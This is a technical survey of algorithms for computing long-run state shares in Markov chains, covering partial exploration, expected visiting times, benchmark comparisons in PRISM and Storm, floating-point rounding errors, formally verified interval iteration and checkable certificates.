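Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019), in *Of Cores*, gave a general account of which states software can leave out. They call a set of states an ε-core if the probability that the system ever leaves it is less than ε. In the example chain, the set {Start, Working, Degraded} is an ε-core for every ε above 0.1, because only one run in ten leaves it. They illustrate the idea with a model of a flight in which cosmic radiation flips critical bits in the aircraft's computer with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The recovery procedure may have many states, but an analyst calculating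 the probability of a safe arrival can skip them all by assuming that every such flight crashes, which changes the answer by at most 10⁻¹⁰.

The same reasoning applies to average rewards. Ashok and colleagues give the example of a component that the system reaches with probability at most 0.001, in a model where no reward exceeds 20, so the component contributes at most 0.02 to the average reward. If the required precision is 0.1, the software does not need to build the component.

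Leaving out states within a bottom component is unsafe, even if the chain seldom enters them. Suppose that Working also led, once in a million steps, to a Repair state that lasts ten million steps on average before the agent returns to Working. A simulation of 10,000 steps would miss Repair about 99 times in 100, but the agent would spend about 90% of its time there in the long run. Once the chain enters a bottom component, it is certain to visit every state there eventually, so the component has no smaller ε-core. Křetínský and Meggendorfer conclude that if the whole system is one bottom component, ignoring even a single state makes guarantees about its infinite-run behaviour impossible. Partial exploration can therefore leave out a bottom component only as a whole, and only if the chain seldom reaches it. It can also leave out seldom-reached states that belong to no bottom component, such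 as those of the aircraft's recovery procedure.

### How the algorithm explores a chain

Starting with no known bottom components, the algorithm repeats these steps until its bounds are precise enough:

1. It samples a path from the start state, building states as the path reaches them. The path ends when it enters a known bottom component or keeps returning to the same states.
2. If paths keep ending because of repeated states, the algorithm searches the explored states for new bottom components.
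3. If the path ended in a known component, the algorithm runs value iteration there until the bounds on the shares are half as wide as before.
4. It then goes back along the path and updates each state's bounds on the probability of reaching that component.

In the example chain, a first path might go from Start to Working and stay there. Working can also move to Degraded, which the software has not explored, so Working alone cannot be a bottom component. After a later path visits Degraded, the software can check that every move from Working or Degraded leads to one of these two states, so together they form the first bottom component it finds. A run from either state never leaves the component, so the lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching it are both 1 for these states. For Start, the lower bound becomes 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9. The upper bound stays at 1 because the software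 has not yet explored where the other move from Start leads.

That other move leads to Stuck. Sampling with the chain's own probabilities would take ten paths on average to find Stuck, and 100,000 if the move had a probability of 0.00001. The algorithm steers its paths instead. It first chooses a target at random, either a known component or the unexplored part of the model, favouring the targets that could still affect the precision most. At each state, it then weights every move by the move's probability times the current upper bound on the probability of reaching the target from the state the move leads to. If the target is the unexplored part, Working gets a weight of 0.9 · 0, since nothing unexplored is reachable from it, and Stuck gets 0.1 · 1. The path therefore goes straight to Stuck, and would do so even if the move were far less likely.

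Steering does not bias the results, because the samples only determine which states the algorithm updates, and each update uses the exact transition probabilities. This guarantee does not hold if software can only observe a system's moves and does not know their probabilities. For that case, Brázdil and colleagues give a separate method whose bounds hold with high probability but leave a small chance of a large error. They leave special techniques for rare events to future work.

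Meggendorfer proves that the sampling version finishes with probability 1 if it keeps returning to the start state and to every successor that could still matter for the precision. The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes, and guided sampling does not improve the worst case.

### The stopping test and the states that it leaves out

Let l(R) be the current lower bound on the probability of reaching a known component R from the start, and let L be the sum of these bounds over all known components. Let w(R) be the largest gap between the lower and upper bounds on any state's share within R. The algorithm stops when

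(1 − L) + sum over all known components R of l(R) · w(R) ≤ ε.

The first term, 1 − L, is the probability mass that the algorithm has not yet assigned to any component. The sum measures the remaining uncertainty within the known components and gives little weight to those with a low l(R). The algorithm can therefore stop while its bounds on the shares in a rarely reached component are still rough.

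In the example, with a required precision of 0.001, the test cannot succeed until the software finds Stuck, because 1 − L is at least 0.1 before then. Once it finds Stuck, L is 1. Stuck's share of its own component is exactly 1, so w is zero there, and only the term 0.9 · w for the component {Working, Degraded} remains. After nine multiplications by 0.45, this w is about 0.00076, and the algorithm stops.

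The test guarantees precision ε for every state s in a known component R. If the share of s within R lies between a and b, its overall share is at least l(R) · a and at most (1 − L + l(R)) · b, since in the worst case all of the unassigned probability belongs to R. The gap between these bounds is (1 − L) · b + l(R) · (b − a). Because b is at most 1 and b − a is at most w(R), the gap cannot exceed the left side of the test, which is at most ε.

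For every state outside the known components, the algorithm returns 0 as both the lower and the upper bound. This is correct for Start, which the chain leaves for good, but wrong for a state in a bottom component that the algorithm has not discovered. Meggendorfer's correctness proof shows that the true share of such a state can be as large as ε. The returned value is therefore within ε of the true share, but it is not the upper bound that the paper's problem statement requires. The zero appears in both the preprint and the published version.

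The example chain shows the effect if the required precision is 0.11. Suppose the software has found the component {Working, Degraded} but not Stuck. After six multiplications, the left side of the test is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.0083, or about 0.107, so the algorithm may stop. It then returns an upper bound of 0 for Stuck, whose true share is 0.1.

At a realistic precision the error is smaller, but it affects the states that a safety case is likely to be about. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and an agent gets permanently stuck with probability 0.00005, or once in 20,000 deployments. The algorithm can then stop without ever finding the stuck state, because the unassigned probability is already small enough. An operator who can tolerate a share of 0.00001 would take the reported upper bound of 0 as proof that the agent meets this limit, although its true share is five times the limit. Guided sampling can find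 very unlikely states quickly, but it does not prevent this error, because the algorithm can stop once the total probability of everything it has not found is below ε.

The fix is to return 1 − L as the upper bound for states outside the known components. The chain ends up in an undiscovered component with probability at most 1 − L, so no state there can have a larger share. When the algorithm stops, 1 − L is at most ε, so the corrected bounds still have the required precision. Křetínský and Meggendorfer make the same worst-case assumption when they count every flight with a bit flip as a crash.

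The corrected bound also covers all the undiscovered states together, so even a thousand bad states in undiscovered components have a total share of at most 1 − L. An operator can therefore certify that a bad condition the search never encountered takes up at most 1 − L of the agent's time. To certify a limit of one in a million, the operator must run the search until 1 − L is below that limit. The search can show that the share is exactly zero only by ruling out every undiscovered component that might contain a bad state.

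### Results on benchmark models

Meggendorfer tested the algorithm with a precision of 10⁻⁴, a limit of 300 seconds per model, one processor core and 8 GB of memory. The comparison included PRISM's "explicit" engine and a program that solves the equations for each component and uses interval iteration for reachability. It also included a "naive" version of the sampling algorithm, which follows the chain's own probabilities instead of steering towards a target. The times below are in seconds:

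| Model | States | Bottom components | PRISM | Equation solving | Naive sampling | Guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brp | 5,192 | 134 | 1.2 | 11 | timeout | 4.9 |
| nand | 56,128 | 16 | 4.9 | 30 | timeout | 64 |
| zeroconf | 251,740 | 10,048 | 99 | 238 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| phil4 | 9,440 | 1 | error | timeout | 51 | 51 |
| rabin3 | 27,766 | 1 | error | out of memory | 178 | 178 |
| branch | 1,087,079 | 1,000 | 155 | timeout | timeout | 20 |

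The sampling algorithm had its largest advantage on zeroconf, a model of a protocol that lets devices on a network choose their own addresses. It was about 100 times as fast as PRISM and more than 200 times as fast as equation solving. Meggendorfer attributes such gains to the algorithm's ability to discard large parts of a model that the chain hardly ever reaches. The algorithm is also most likely to return a false upper bound of 0 on such models, because the parts it never builds may contain bottom components.

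The models phil4 and rabin3 each consist of a single bottom component, so partial exploration has nothing to leave out. The software explored each model fully and then computed the shares from average rewards. The two sampling columns are therefore identical, and the results are a test of value iteration only. Value iteration finished on both models, unlike equation solving.

On nand, guided sampling took twice as long as equation solving and 13 times as long as PRISM. It was also slower than PRISM on brp. The algorithm does badly when a chain has many bottom components and is likely to reach each of them, because it can then discard almost nothing and has to carry bounds for every component back along the sampled paths. Each new component it discovers adds work, since it must then bound the probability of reaching one more target.

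PRISM's results come without a guarantee, so its times are for a different task. The sampling program also did extra work to reduce rounding errors, which slowed it noticeably.

The experiments provide less evidence about how well the two halves of the algorithm work together. The models came from PRISM's benchmark suite, with actions chosen uniformly at random wherever there was a choice. In all of these models, either every bottom component has one state or the whole model is a single component. The software needs no value iteration for the shares when the components have one state each, and no sampling when there is only one component. Meggendorfer therefore built the branch model by hand, with both a part that the chain leaves for good and several larger bottom components. Guided sampling took 20 seconds on its million states, compared with 155 for PRISM, but this is one artificial model.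 None of the benchmarks is the induced chain of a trained policy.

These results also depend on the precision of 10⁻⁴. Meggendorfer observed that the running time can rise drastically at a precision such as 10⁻⁸, and that solving the equations exactly may then be faster for some components. A future version could choose between the two approaches for each component, and accept rougher bounds where the chain is unlikely to go. The 2024 method of Mertens and colleagues was faster in their own tests, but it builds the whole chain. They name combining it with partial exploration as future work.

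## The 2024 method: bounds from expected visiting times

The 2023 algorithm may need a separate run of value iteration for every state of a bottom component, and it guarantees only a bound on absolute error. Mertens and colleagues remove both limits by computing the expected number of visits to each state. One computation gives the probability of reaching each bottom component, and one more per component gives the long-run share of time spent in each of its states, with a guaranteed bound on relative error.

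### One equation system for all visits

The expected visiting time of a state is the expected number of steps the chain spends there over an infinite run. This number is infinite for any reachable state in a bottom component, because a run that enters the component keeps returning to the state. The method therefore computes visiting times only for transient states, those outside all bottom components, where the times are always finite.

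Every visit to a state s is either the start of the run or a move into s from some state t. Let ι(s) be the probability that the chain starts in s. The expected visiting times x then satisfy, for every transient state s,

x(s) = ι(s) + sum over all transient states t of x(t) · P(t, s).

The agent that always restarts when it is degraded has two transient states, Working and Degraded. If it starts in Working, the equations are

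x(Working) = 1 + 0.95 · x(Working) + 0.9 · x(Degraded) and x(Degraded) = 0.05 · x(Working).

The solution is the 200 visits to Working and 10 to Degraded found earlier from the chances of leaving each state for good.

These equations use the moves into each state, whereas those for reachability and expected reward use the moves out of it. The expected number of visits to a single state can also be computed as an expected total reward, with a reward of 1 in that state, but this requires a separate equation system for each state. The system over incoming moves gives the expected visits to all states at once, for one given start. It comes from Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, which also defines a matrix with the expected visits for every possible start. Computing that matrix means inverting another with a row for every transient state, which is infeasible for large models.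 The 2024 work adds an iterative method for solving the system with a proven bound on the error.

### Interval iteration on the visits

Plain value iteration can be as inaccurate here as it is for reachability. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a chain that starts in s₁ and moves with probability 0.1 to s₂, where it stays at each step with probability p. The expected number of visits to s₂ is 0.1/(1 − p), or 100 if p is 0.999. An iteration that stops once the values change by at most 0.1 ends after two steps and returns 0.1. One that stops once the relative change is at most 0.1 ends after at most 11 steps and returns a number below 1, however close p is to 1.

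Interval iteration avoids this but needs an upper bound to start from. Mertens and colleagues use the bound 1/(1 − return probability) from Baier and colleagues. The expected number of visits is this bound multiplied by the probability of ever reaching the state.

The running example in the 2024 paper has four transient states. The chain starts in s₁ with probability 0.4 and in s₃ with probability 0.6. From s₃ it moves to s₁ with probability 0.7 and to s₄ with probability 0.3. From s₁ it moves to s₂ or s₄ with equal probability, and s₂ always leads back to s₁. From s₄ it stays in s₄ with probability 0.8 and moves to each of two bottom components with probability 0.1.

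| State | Return probability | Starting upper bound | Expected visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.5 | 2 | 1.64 |
| s₂ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.82 |
| s₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| s₄ | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |

The lower bounds start at 0. Each step inserts the current bounds into the right-hand side of the equations. In the first step this would raise the upper bound for s₁ to 0.4 + 2 + 0.7 = 3.1, so the software keeps the old value of 2. For a required absolute error of ε = 0.05, it stops when every upper bound is within 0.1 of its lower bound and returns the midpoints.

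| Step | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 5 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0 to 5 |
| 2 | 0.82 to 1.82 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.38 to 5 |
| 22 | 1.639 to 1.640 | 0.819 to 0.820 | 0.6 | 4.899 to 5 |
| 23 | 1.639 to 1.640 | 0.819 to 0.820 | 0.6 | 4.919 to 5 |

The upper bound for s₄ is exact from the start, because the chain is certain to reach that state. Its lower bound rises slowly, since each later step removes only a fifth of the remaining gap between the bounds. The gap is 0.101 after 22 steps, which is slightly too wide, and 0.081 after 23, when the software returns about 4.96.

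Interval iteration failed for the shares within a bottom component because multiplying by P leaves the total gap unchanged. For transient states, the gap tends to zero because every step moves some of their probability, and part of the gap with it, into the bottom components.

### From visits to long-run shares

Once the visits are known, the probability of reaching a bottom component B takes only a sum. It is the probability of starting in B plus the expected number of moves into B:

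P(reach B) = sum over all s in B of [ι(s) + sum over all transient states t of x(t) · P(t, s)].

The chain makes at most one such move, so the expected number of moves equals the probability of making one. In the running example, the chain visits s₄ five times in expectation and moves to each component with probability 0.1 per visit, so it reaches each component with probability 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This method solves one equation system for all bottom components, while the usual approach solves one for each, or 10,048 for the zeroconf model.

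The shares within a component need a further step, because the expected visiting times there are infinite. Mertens and colleagues pick any state v of the component, add a new end state, and redirect every move into v to the end state. The chain starts in v and stops when it would have returned to v. All the original states of the component become transient, and their expected visiting times are the expected numbers of visits in one round trip from v. Dividing each of these by their sum gives the shares.

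In {Working, Degraded}, let v be Working. The agent starts with one visit to Working. With probability 0.95 its next move would be to Working again, so the round trip ends. With probability 0.05 it moves to Degraded and stays there for two steps on average. The equations are

x(Working) = 1 and x(Degraded) = 0.05 · 1 + 0.5 · x(Degraded),

so the visits are 1 and 0.1. Their total is 1.1, and the shares are 1/1.1 = 10/11 and 0.1/1.1 = 1/11, as before.

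The equations also show why this works for any component. For every state except v, the expected visits satisfy x(s) = sum over all t of x(t) · P(t, s), which is the equation for the stationary distribution. The equation also holds for v, because both sides equal 1. The left side is 1 because each round trip visits v once, and the right side is the expected number of redirected moves, which is 1 because the chain is certain to return to v. The expected visits therefore solve x = xP, and scaling them to sum to 1 gives the only solution that is a distribution.

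Textbooks contain closely related ideas. LibreTexts' *Mean First Passage Time for Ergodic Chains* turns one state of such a component into an end state and counts visits to the others before the chain reaches it. Mertens and colleagues note that the formula for the shares also follows from renewal theory, which studies processes that repeatedly start afresh. They add a proof of how errors in the visit counts carry over to the shares.

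Any choice of v gives the right shares, but some choices need more steps. With Working as v, the error in the visits halves at each step. With Degraded as v, the chain stays in Working with probability 0.95 at each step of the round trip, so the error shrinks by only 5% per step. Reducing the error to a thousandth takes 10 steps with Working and 135 with Degraded, so a frequently visited state is the better choice here. Periodic chains need no special treatment. In the chain that alternates between A and B, a round trip from A visits each state once, and the iteration finds this exactly after two steps.

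Redirection doesn't speed up every slow component. If the chain moves between two groups of states only once in ten million steps, a round trip from v that enters the group not containing v takes about ten million steps to leave it. The iteration has to follow these long trips, so it needs millions of steps, as the power method does.

The same counts work in continuous time, where the chain stays in each state for a random period. The expected total time in a state is its expected number of visits multiplied by the average length of a visit. Suppose a visit to Working lasts one minute on average and a visit to Degraded lasts three. A round trip then includes, on average, 1 minute in Working and 0.3 minutes in Degraded, so the share of time in Degraded within the component rises from 1/11 to 3/13.

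Visiting times are also useful for systems that eventually fail. By solving one more equation system, Mertens and colleagues compute the expected reward before the chain enters a bottom component, separately for each component in which it may end up. The standard approach again needs one system per component. An operator could use these values to compare how much work an agent completes before each kind of permanent failure.

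### How relative errors add up

Suppose every computed visiting time within a component has a relative error of at most ε, so that their sum does too. A share is one visiting time divided by the sum. In the worst case the numerator is too large by a factor of 1 + ε and the denominator too small by a factor of 1 − ε, which makes the share too large by the fraction

(1 + ε)/(1 − ε) − 1 = 2ε/(1 − ε).

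For ε = 0.001, this is just over 0.002.

The probability of reaching a component is a sum of visiting times multiplied by known transition probabilities, so its relative error is no larger than that of the visits. The overall share is the product of this probability and the share within the component. If their relative errors are at most ε₁ and ε₂, the product has a relative error of at most

(1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) − 1 = ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₁ε₂.

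These rules let the software work backwards from the precision the user wants. For a final error of 0.1%, computing all visiting times to within 0.03% is enough. The reaching probability is then accurate to within 0.03%, the share within the component to within about 0.06%, and their product to within about 0.09%.

The method gives an estimate for each state with a known relative error, which converts into sound bounds. If the estimate is d and its relative error is at most ε, the true share lies between d/(1 + ε) and d/(1 − ε). For Degraded, an estimate of 0.0818 with an error of at most 0.1% means the overall share is between 0.0817 and 0.0819.

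### Solving one component at a time

The topological approach, which solves one strongly connected component at a time, also works for visiting times. The software solves the components forwards from the start, the reverse of the order for reachability, because the visits to a state depend on the states that lead into it.

In the running example, the order is {s₃}, {s₁, s₂}, {s₄}. The chain visits s₃ only at the start, so x(s₃) is 0.6. The component {s₁, s₂} receives 0.4 starts and 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.42 moves from s₃, all into s₁. Solving its two equations with this inflow of 0.82 gives x(s₁) = 1.64 and x(s₂) = 0.82. The last state, s₄, receives 0.3 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 1.64 = 1, and the chain leaves it with probability 0.2 at each step, so x(s₄) is 1/0.2 = 5. This division replaces the 23 steps that raised the lower bound for s₄ towards 5.

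If the software solves each component only approximately, the next component starts from a slightly wrong inflow and adds its own error. If the relative error in each component is at most ε, the relative error after m components in a row is at most (1 + ε)ᵐ − 1, or roughly m · ε when this is small. To guarantee a total error of at most 0.1%, the software must keep the error per component below about 0.033% when the longest sequence has three components, and below about 0.0001% when it has a thousand.

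Absolute errors can grow much faster. A small error in the inflow to a component affects every later visit that results from it, so the error grows in a component where the chain lingers. Each incoming move can also add its own error. Mertens and colleagues prove a bound for absolute errors that contains powers of the number of incoming moves and divides by the smallest probability of never returning to a state. In the running example, if each component has an absolute error of ε, the total error is only guaranteed to be at most 31ε, compared with about 3ε for relative errors.

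### When the bad state is one in a million

Suppose an operator can tolerate an agent spending at most one step in a million in a state called Breach, where it exposes confidential data. In the example chain, let Working lead to Breach with probability 0.000001, reduce the probability of staying in Working by the same amount, and let Breach always lead back to Working. The expected number of visits to Breach in a round trip from Working is then 0.000001. Dividing this by the total of about 1.1 expected visits and multiplying by the 0.9 probability of reaching the component gives an overall share of 0.82 in a million, slightly below the limit.

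With a relative error of at most 0.1%, the operator can prove this, because the bounds are about 0.817 and 0.819 in a million. An absolute precision would have to be finer than 0.00000018 to be sure of settling the question, which is more than five hundred times as fine as the 0.0001 that Meggendorfer used in the 2023 experiments. To choose that precision, the operator would also have to know in advance roughly how rare the state is.

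The relative guarantee needs no such advance knowledge, because the stopping test compares each state's gap with that state's own lower bound. The test treats the relative gap as infinite while the lower bound is 0, so the iteration cannot stop until every reachable transient state has a positive lower bound. Unlike the 2023 algorithm, the method cannot overlook a bottom component, because it builds the whole chain and finds all the components before computing any bounds.

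This rigour requires the software to resolve every rare state to the same relative precision, including harmless ones. That adds many steps only where the error shrinks slowly.

### Experiments in Storm

Mertens and colleagues built their methods into the model checker Storm and tested them with four processor cores, 12 GB of memory and a 30-minute time limit. They used 62 instances for visiting times and 79 for stationary distributions, mostly from a standard benchmark set. They also published the benchmarks, scripts and original log files.

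A result for visiting times counted as wrong if it differed by more than 0.1% from the exact value, where a computation with exact fractions had produced one. Value iteration gave 7 wrong results, and GMRES, a standard iterative solver for linear equations, gave 2. Both used a stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, a thousand times stricter than the accuracy test. Both methods were wrong more often when they solved one component at a time, because their errors accumulated. Interval iteration always gave correct results.

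On easy instances, GMRES and direct solution of the equations were faster than interval iteration. Interval iteration caught up on harder instances because it scales better to large models than direct solution does. Solving one component at a time made the methods faster overall. Computing with exact fractions was much slower than the other methods.

The largest reported chain models the Fast Dice Roller, Lumbroso's algorithm for drawing a number from 1 to N with fair coin flips. Each outcome is a bottom component with one state, so the stationary distribution shows whether all outcomes are equally likely. For N = 6, certain intermediate states have an expected visiting time of 1/3, and each leads to a given outcome with probability 1/2, which gives the required 1/6. For N = 32,000, the chain has 4,800,255 states, and the new approach solved it within the 30-minute limit. The usual approach,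 which solves a separate equation system for each outcome, was much slower. On these models, even computing with exact fractions took about as long as interval iteration.

Each of the 32,000 outcomes has a share of only about 0.00003, so relative precision is essential. But the test covers only the probabilities of reaching components, because redirection is not used when every bottom component has a single state.

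On the wider set of stationary distributions, Mertens and colleagues compared Storm with PRISM and with both versions of the 2023 sampling tool. All of Storm's methods except the usual approach with exact fractions were faster than these, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. Guided sampling and PRISM were much faster than naive sampling. The comparison, if anything, favoured the 2023 tool, which had to meet only an absolute precision of 0.001, while Storm's interval iteration had to meet a relative precision of 0.001. Mertens and colleagues did not check the results of PRISM or the 2023 tool for correctness in this experiment. The benchmark models also all fit in memory, so the experiment could not test the main strength of partial exploration, which is that it can finish on a chain too large to build.

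Mertens and colleagues conjecture that visiting times could help such a search by identifying the parts of a chain that matter most. The 2025 journal version, *Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains*, contains detailed proofs and a discussion of Markov decision processes, among other additions, according to RWTH Aachen's notice *Paper in Journal on Automated Reasoning*. Storm's website lists the 2024 paper among work that is largely available in the released software. Storm reached version 1.13.0 in May 2026.

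The fastest of Storm's own methods for stationary distributions used visiting times only for the probabilities of reaching components and solved all equations with GMRES. It was also the least accurate, although no method gave a wrong result in this part of the tests. Direct solution was also faster than interval iteration, and it worked best when visiting times supplied both the reaching probabilities and the shares within components. An operator who needs only a good estimate would therefore choose direct solution, whose only source of error is rounding, but it gives no bound on that error. Interval iteration bounds the error from stopping early, but Storm's version does not yet use the safe rounding of *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021), so its bounds are also proven only for arithmetic without rounding errors.

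## Rounding errors and certificates that can be checked separately, 2022 to 2026

The proofs for interval iteration and the two methods for stationary distributions assume exact arithmetic and a program without bugs. Ordinary software rounds numbers and has bugs, so it can print a false bound even when its algorithm is sound. Researchers have responded by controlling the direction of rounding, by proving programs correct, and by making software produce evidence that a much simpler program can check.

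### How rounding makes a correct bound false

Model checkers usually store numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds every result to the nearest number it can store. In the example chain, 0.8179 is a correct lower bound on the share of Working, because the true share is 9/11 ≈ 0.8182. A computer that kept only two significant digits would round this bound to 0.82, which is above the true share.

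In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns showed that the same thing happens with 16 digits. He tested several model checkers on whether a small chain reaches its target with probability at most 1/2. The true probability is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸, so the correct answer is no, but the nearest number in double precision is exactly 0.5. The model checker mcsta ran interval iteration and reported 0.5 as both bounds, so its interval excluded the true value. Storm also gave the wrong answer, even when Hartmanns requested a sound algorithm. PRISM's interval iteration gave the correct result at a precision of 10⁻¹¹ but the wrong one at the stricter 10⁻¹². PRISM and Storm were both right when they computed with exact fractions, but this works only for relatively small models.

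An error of 10⁻¹⁸ matters only if the limit is extremely close to the true value, but rounding errors can add up over many steps. Hartmanns gives the example of a Patriot missile battery that measured time by multiplying its clock count by a rounded value of 1/10. After 100 hours of operation, the accumulated error shifted the calculated position of an incoming missile by more than half a kilometre. The battery failed to intercept the missile, which killed 28 people.

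### Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up

The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, lets a program choose the direction of rounding. Hartmanns's version of interval iteration rounds down in every operation on a lower bound and up in every operation on an upper bound. It does the same with the transition probabilities, since a number such as 1/10 has no exact binary form. It also rounds the gap between the bounds up before comparing it with the required precision, to avoid stopping too early. The bounds may be slightly wider than with exact arithmetic, but they always enclose the true value.

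Safe rounding can stop the bounds from converging. In the 10⁻⁷ case, where an agent waits to succeed or fail, each step raises the lower bound by 2·10⁻⁷ times its distance from 0.5. Once this increase is as small as the rounding error, roughly 10⁻¹⁶, rounding down cancels it, and the bound can get stuck up to about a billionth below 0.5. If success and failure each had a probability of 10⁻¹² per step, it could get stuck almost 0.0001 below. Hartmanns's program therefore also stops when no value changes any more, in which case it returns an interval wider than the user requested.

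The time that safe rounding takes depends on the processor. Hartmanns compared several computers on 31 benchmarks. With older instructions, the program needs a separate command to change the rounding direction. On a Windows laptop, the standard C function for this slowed the computation drastically, while direct processor commands roughly doubled the running time. Updating all the lower bounds first and then all the upper bounds requires fewer changes of direction. Safe rounding then added negligible time, although this order of updates was itself up to twice as slow as the usual one. The newer AVX-512 instructions specify the rounding direction within each operation, and with them safe rounding added almost no time.

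### A verified program for reachability

Hartmanns wrote that with correct rounding, only implementation bugs could still cause wrong results. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues give an example in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*: mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards diverged on some inputs. They also found an omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration. It affects only one of the 78 models in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection, so ordinary testing could easily miss it.

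To rule out such errors, Kohlen and colleagues used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which users write mathematical proofs and a small trusted core checks every step. They first proved that interval iteration with real numbers gives correct bounds that converge. This included proving a step that Haddad and Monmege had claimed without details. They then turned the algorithm into executable code through a series of small changes, and proved that each change keeps the bounds correct. One change replaces real numbers with floating-point numbers and directed rounding. The result is a program in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code.

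The final theorem states that whenever this program finishes, the true probability of reaching the target from each state lies between the two numbers computed for that state. The theorem does not bound the gap between the numbers, because rounding can stop them from converging.

Kohlen and colleagues replaced mcsta's interval iteration with the verified program and ran it on 49 benchmark instances of one million to 100 million states each. In practice it converged to the required precision of 10⁻⁶ on all of them within the ten-minute limit. It was about as fast as two unverified versions and used about 20% more memory than mcsta's original code. Earlier verified programs for decision processes had used exact arithmetic and were too slow to compete with ordinary tools.

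The theorem applies once the model is in memory in the right form. mcsta still uses unverified code to read the model file, build the states, merge loops and convert fractions to floating-point numbers. A bug in any of these steps could make the result wrong. Verified programs for finding strongly connected components have existed since 2023, and verified programs for finding the corresponding structures in decision processes since 2024.

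The verified code covers reachability but not stationary distributions. It can bound the probability of reaching a bottom component, but not the share of time the chain spends in each state within one. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) uses the same proof assistant to formalise a different technique, for Markov chains with rewards.

### Certificates for reachability and expected reward

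Verifying a program takes a lot of work, and any later improvement needs a new proof. The alternative is to have the software output a certificate, data that a separate, simple program can use to confirm the result without repeating the computation. Only the checker then has to be correct, because it rejects any false results caused by bugs or rounding errors in the original software.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) defines certificates for all finite Markov decision processes, and so for all finite Markov chains. To certify upper bounds on the probability of reaching a target, the software outputs a number x(s) for each state s. The checker confirms that x is 1 in the target and that, everywhere else, x(s) is at least the weighted average of x over the successors of s. Optimistic value iteration applies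 the same test to its guesses.

Reversing the inequality is not enough to check a lower bound. In the example chain, Stuck leads only to itself, so the false claim that every state reaches Working with probability 1 would pass the reversed test.

Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by requiring a rank for every state with a positive lower bound. The target has rank 0, and every other ranked state must have at least one successor with a lower rank. Following these successors leads to the target, so only states that can reach it can have a rank. This is a valid certificate for the example chain:

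| State | Lower bound on reaching Working | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 1 |
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Degraded | 1 | 1 |
| Stuck | 0 | none |

For Start, the checker computes 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9, which is at least the claimed bound. Stuck cannot have a rank, because its only successor would need a lower one, so its lower bound must be 0.

Certificates for expected rewards work similarly, with the reward of the current state added to the average. The agent that always restarts when degraded takes 210 steps on average to get stuck from Working, and 190 from Degraded. A checker can confirm these numbers with two calculations:

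1 + 0.95 · 210 + 0.05 · 190 = 210 and 1 + 0.9 · 210 = 190.

Interval iteration needed about 4,000 steps to get within a millionth of the same result. For the upper bound, the checker also needs ranks to confirm that the agent can get stuck from either state.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound, and generated a verified checker that uses exact fractions. They also changed Storm to output certificates, and the checks exposed several bugs in this code during development.

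Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates, because a rounding error in the last digit can break one of the inequalities even when the computed bounds are very close to the true values. Directed rounding and smoothing each reduced the number of failures. Smoothing mixes a fraction of each old value into the new one, so that the values eventually keep moving strictly in one direction. The best version of interval iteration combined directed rounding with a small amount of smoothing. An exact algorithm never produced an invalid certificate, but it ran out of time or memory on some models that interval iteration could solve.

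Chatterjee and colleagues used these two methods to certify the results for 396 of 447 benchmark instances, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per run. These were the first formally certified reference results for the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, which developers use to test their tools. Neither method certified a result for the other 51 instances, but their reference results may still be correct.

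Producing a certificate usually made interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times slower, while the exact algorithm typically took less than twice as long. The verified checker finished within a few seconds on models with up to about 100,000 states and usually within 30 seconds on models with up to a million, with much of this time spent reading the files. On models with more than ten million states, the software usually timed out before producing a certificate, whereas the verified program of Kohlen and colleagues handled models with up to 100 million states. Kohlen and colleagues had noted that a certificate checker needs the entire model as input, which may limit its speed. Storm's construction of the model from its description remains unverified, as do the export and reading of the files.

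### A certificate for the long-run average

A certificate for the long-run average is even simpler. It consists of one number h(s) for each state. Let c(s) be the cost of a step in s, and let (Ph)(s) be the weighted average of h over the successors of s. If

ρ + h(s) ≤ c(s) + (Ph)(s)

in every state of a finite chain, then the long-run average cost is at least ρ. If the reversed inequality holds in every state, the average cost is at most ρ. Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs*, take this result from Puterman's 1994 textbook as their starting point.

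To prove it, apply the inequality at each of the first N steps, take expectations and add the results. Most of the h terms cancel, which leaves

expected total cost ≥ N · ρ + h(start) − (expected value of h after N steps).

When we divide by N, both h terms shrink to zero as N grows, because h is bounded on a finite chain. The average cost is therefore at least ρ.

For the share of Degraded within {Working, Degraded}, the starting guess from the 2023 method, 0 and 1.8, can serve as h:

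| State | c | Ph | h | c + Ph − h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · 1.8 = 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Degraded | 1 | 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 1.8 = 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.10 |

The inequality holds in both states for ρ = 0.09, and the reversed inequality holds for ρ = 0.10, which confirms the earlier bounds of 9% and 10%. The difference of 1.8 between the two entries approximates the expected number of extra degraded steps from starting in Degraded, which is 20/11 ≈ 1.82. If the difference were exactly 20/11, the last column would be 1/11 in both rows, which would prove that the share is exactly 1/11.

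Value iteration produces such an h automatically. If h is its current list of totals, the last column is the increase in the next step, so the totals certify the same bounds that the 2023 method gets from these increases. When the software stops, it already has a certificate in memory and only needs to save it.

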